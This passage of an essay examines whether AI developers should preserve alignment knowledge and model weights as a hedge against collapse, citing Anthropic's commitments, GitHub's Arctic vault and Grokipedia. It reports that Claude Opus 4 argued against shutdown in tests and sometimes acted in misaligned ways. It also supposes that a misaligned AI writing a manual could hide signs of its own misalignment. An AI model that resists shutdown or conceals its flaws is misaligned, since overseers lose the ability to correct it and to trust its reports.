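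Developers also create part of the risk, so it seems fair to ask them to pay for some of the hedges. But a company could advertise its vault as proof of responsibility while spending less on prevention.

### Who has asked for what

Proposals aimed specifically at developers mostly concern hedges other than archives, such as the compulsory insurance that Trout and Weil want and Finnveden's ideas for training less spiteful systems. Archive proposals are usually more general. MacAskill, for example, recommends durable copies of alignment ideas and general science but doesn't say who should make them. Blanco and colleagues suggest "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge that would speed up rebuilding, and call them a form of insurance for civilisation.

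In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's promise to store its old models and asks for practical ways to keep some of them accessible.

| Proposal | Made by | Directed at | What a developer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ideas and general science on paper, microfilm or metal | MacAskill | Anyone worried about long-term risks | Unpublished research and money |
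| Durable copies of aligned AI systems | MacAskill | The same | The systems themselves |
| Alignment backup kits | The LessWrong proposal | Volunteers and donors | Internal manuals and printing |
| Recovery kits | Blanco and colleagues | Society in general | Text collections and storage |
| Continued access to retired models | Mowshowitz | AI companies | Computers to run the models |

Developers are also unusually well placed to record the practical know-how that papers leave out, because they have logs of training runs that went wrong and engineers' messages diagnosing them. A manual that explained 50 failures, with the first symptoms of each, might come closer than papers do to teaching what people learn in an apprenticeship.

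### Anthropic's stored models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released or used heavily internally. Weights are the internal settings that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

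The company also interviews each model before retirement and stores the answers with its own analysis. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced a standard procedure and a trial support page. It doesn't promise to act on every preference a model expresses. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

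Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, asks why it is important to keep the weights at all. Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even after better ones appear.
- Researchers want to compare old models with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

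None of these is about survivors of a catastrophe, though the first is an argument for prevention. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced shutdown, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when testers left it no other option. A model that expects Anthropic to keep its weights may have less reason to resist shutdown. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of this, but researchers could repeat the scenarios with and without the promise.

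The time limit makes the commitment a poor hedge against a survivable collapse. A collapse that destroyed industry would probably destroy Anthropic too, ending the commitment just when survivors might want the models.

Storing a model costs very little. A model with a trillion two-byte weights occupies 2 terabytes, or about $30 worth of hard disk at 2025 prices. Running old models for the public is expensive, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer. In *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, Anthropic says it hopes past models will become publicly available again at some point. Mowshowitz wrote that the company's first steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

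### Would survivors want the weights?

Any society able to run a stored AI system may be close to building advanced AI of its own. An aligned system would then be an extremely valuable adviser, but one that only seemed aligned could expose the new civilisation to the same danger the previous one faced.

Suppose the rerun carries a 10% risk of permanent failure. An aligned system from the archive would lower it to 5%, while a misaligned one would raise it to 30%. All three figures are invented. If a is the chance that the stored system really is aligned, storing it reduces the risk when

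5a + 30(1 − a) < 10

which requires a to be above 80%. The threshold falls to 50% if a misaligned system would raise the risk only to 15%.

Evidence about a could be much better after a successful first run, when people had lived alongside powerful systems for some time. MacAskill's proposal fits that case. Today's models are less capable, so an old copy would probably do less harm, but a society on the verge of superintelligence would also learn less from it. A written account of how the model behaved might be as useful as the model and could be read without a data centre.

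### Code in the Arctic and data in glass

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, has gone further than most companies in building a physical archive. It copied every active public project on 2 February 2020, and its partner Piql wrote the data to photographic film. GitHub (2020) reports 21 terabytes on 186 reels, although GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* gives the number of reels as 188. The reels are stored in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, under 250 metres of permafrost, and hold the work of nearly four million developers.

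GitHub says its Arctic Code Vault aims to preserve open-source software for 1,000 years. It doesn't present the vault as a hedge against AI. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used toolkits for training AI models, were public when GitHub took the vault's snapshot in early 2020, so the vault should contain both. It can't contain any alignment research done since then, so a recovering society that found only this vault would learn more about building AI than about controlling it.

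The vault shows how compact such an archive can be. It holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels, or about 113 gigabytes per reel. At that density, the English Wikipedia's 20 gigabytes of text would take less than a fifth of a reel, and the trillion-weight model would take 18 reels.

Project Silica, Microsoft's glass storage technology, has a more commercial purpose. Microsoft developed it for ordinary long-term storage and presents it as an alternative to magnetic tapes and hard drives, which degrade within decades and so cause problems for archivists and data centres. The newer method needs only one laser pulse for each mark and one camera to read the plate, where the older reader needed three. Black says the team was glad to publish so that others could build on the work. Someone could also use the glass for a catastrophe archive.

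### Musk's encyclopedia in space

Elon Musk's plan comes closest to a hedge against collapse. In October 2025 his company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia, a Wikipedia rival written by its AI model Grok. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch* quotes him as saying he wants to etch copies of it "in a stable oxide" and place them in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars.

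He gave his reason in a post the following month. According to Soap Central, citing Business Insider, he wants to preserve knowledge for future civilisations "should ours perish or subside into barbarism", and he pointed to the loss of the Library of Alexandria. This is a hedge against collapse, but he doesn't mention AI as the cause in the quoted passage.

The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s Vision of Digital Immortality*, which covers a post Musk wrote in January 2026, found no confirmed timetable for sending copies of Grokipedia. Gil (2026), in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*, relays the legal publication Lawfare's finding that no article on the site seemed to have changed since 24 April. The SpaceX entry still described the company's June stock market launch as upcoming. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had resumed edits and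 redesigned the site by the end of September.

The months of inactivity suggest that it is risky to depend on one company's attention, since etching copies and sending them to Mars would take far more effort than keeping a website current. The outdated entry on a stock market launch wouldn't itself matter to survivors.

### What a developer's archive would cost

Suppose a developer stores the earlier set of a thousand research papers (40 volumes, or about 60 million characters) at each of eight sites. At the Blocks and Files price of $100 per megabyte, storing one set in DNA would cost $6,000, and storing all eight would cost $48,000. The table compares this with print, at a guessed $100 per volume, and with stone, at the masons' price of £1.95 per letter, converted at $1.30 to the pound. The last column assumes that the developer invests $100 billion a year, a round figure chosen to keep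 the arithmetic simple.

| Medium | One set | Eight sets | Share of a year's investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed paper | $4,000 | $32,000 | 0.00003% |
| DNA | $6,000 | $48,000 | 0.00005% |
| Engraved stone | $152 million | $1.2 billion | 1.2% |

A company of this size can afford to preserve a large archive. Storing the whole English Wikipedia in DNA would cost $2 million a set, or $16 million for eight sets, which is 0.016% of the year's investment. The earlier example of a $200 million archive, which allows for vaults and upkeep, comes to 0.2%. Even engraving 60 million letters in stone, which would be an unreasonable choice, would take little more than 1%.

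Researchers' time is the scarcer resource. Suppose 20 alignment researchers spend a year writing a manual of what they know. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that doubling the work of 500 safety researchers would avert another 3% of bad outcomes from AI. If each of the 500 works for 20 years, doubling their work adds 10,000 researcher-years, and 20 researcher-years would avert about 0.006% of bad outcomes. If the risk of a bad outcome is 10%, spending those 20 researcher-years on the manual instead would leave the risk about 0.0006 percentage points higher.

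The earlier estimates of an archive's effect on the rerun were 0.09 points under optimistic assumptions and 0.00045 points under pessimistic ones. The manual is 150 times as valuable as the lost prevention on the first estimate and slightly less valuable than it on the second. Writing the manual could also help prevention, since new employees would read it and colleagues would find mistakes in it. I expect that benefit to be larger than the benefit to survivors, but neither has been measured.

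### Stolen weights and split keys

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Extra copies protect against loss, but they also give thieves more targets. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft within 20 years is 18% with one copy and 80% with eight.

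A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five custodians so that any three together can unlock the weights. Suppose each part of the key has a 50% chance of surviving a collapse and a 10% chance of being stolen. Survivors then have a 50% chance of recovering the key, the same as with one undivided copy, while a thief's chance of getting it drops from 10% to 0.9%.

The scheme works less well if survivors can't travel or communicate. If each part has only a 20% chance of surviving within their reach, they have about a 6% chance of assembling three, compared with a 20% chance of recovering an undivided key. The worse the collapse, the more likely the intended users are to be locked out.

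Most written alignment knowledge doesn't need to be kept secret. Developers could publish descriptions of failures and withhold only the weights and the details that would help a rival or an attacker.

### Copyright and privacy

Authors and publishers have sued several AI developers over books in their training data. Printing the same books for eight vaults would create more copies, and plaintiffs might learn from an inventory of the vaults what the company had collected. American law lets libraries and archives make a few preservation copies in certain circumstances, but an AI company probably wouldn't qualify because it isn't a library.

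Sealing the vaults until a collapse would answer the commercial objection, since copies nobody can read wouldn't reduce book sales, but it would also hide the archive from the people who might need it. The company could avoid most of the problem by starting with public-domain books, openly licensed works and its own research, which cover nearly everything in an alignment manual.

Personal information is harder to handle on a medium that nobody can edit. A website's owner can correct a false biography, but an error on a plate on the Moon will last as long as the plate. The Hans India describes people submitting their life stories for copies in space, so Musk's plan would soon face this problem. Model weights pose a related problem, since models can memorise names and addresses from their training text. This would not threaten anyone's privacy if survivors recovered the weights centuries later,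 but it could if someone stole them next year.

### Archives full of AI-written text

An archive is less useful if its readers can't tell which parts a person checked. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia's articles often copied Wikipedia almost entirely, and that the information and sources were error-prone where the two differed. Musk had said his team told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete".

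If a vault held both encyclopedias, an error that Grok copied from Wikipedia would appear in both. Survivors might trust the error more because two seemingly independent accounts agreed on it.

If a developer uses its own AI to write an alignment manual, a misaligned system could leave out the signs of its own misalignment or recommend a method that doesn't work. A society without advanced AI couldn't test the advice for generations, so human researchers would need to check the important passages and label the rest as unchecked.

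Old snapshots help with general knowledge. GitHub's vault dates from before AI systems wrote much software, and Wikipedia releases a new downloadable copy every month, so an archivist can keep one from before 2022 alongside a recent one. Survivors could use the older copy to learn how to smelt iron, for example, and lose little by doing so.

### Who should hold the copies

A developer is the obvious party to store its own model weights, but it is a bad choice to hold the only copy of anything survivors would need. It may go bankrupt or change owners well before any catastrophe, and it has reasons to leave embarrassing failures out of the record.

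Libraries have a better record of keeping things for centuries, and GitHub has already used them. GitHub (2020) announced copies for significant libraries around the world. Plushcap's *GitHub Archive Program*, a summary of that announcement, names the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford's libraries, with another set at GitHub's headquarters. These sets contain selected important projects rather than the whole vault. CLOCKSS, a similar arrangement for academic publishing, keeps digital copies of 61.4 million papers and 550,000 books at 12 locations, though survivors would need power and working computers to read them.

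Museums and libraries are also starting to consider how to preserve AI models. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), on plans for a shared European heritage platform, discusses how much data institutions should keep and where to store it. It reports that researchers already struggle to share prompts and models that reliably produce the same results. The aim is long-term research and reuse, but survivors of a catastrophe would have even more trouble getting consistent results, so any stored model would need a printed description of its file format, training and known faults.

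Escrow is a workable compromise for unpublished knowledge. Software suppliers already deposit source code with an outside agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. An AI developer could deposit sealed alignment manuals with several libraries on similar terms. After a collapse there might be no court to decide whether the terms had been met, so the librarians would need advance permission to open the manuals on their own judgement.

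A developer could put such an arrangement in its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Sienicki and Sienicki list preservation and recovery among the measures against AI catastrophe, alongside capability tests, limits on autonomy and access, monitoring and international coordination. They also point out that preparations for recovery must begin before a failure. A useful commitment would specify the material to be preserved, its custodians and the date of the next update, and would remain in force if the company closed.

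It should also require a test of the manual. The developer could give a printed copy to a few engineers who had never worked on alignment and ask them, without internet access, to find the fault in a small model deliberately trained badly. If the engineers failed, the manual's writers would still be available to explain what they had left out.
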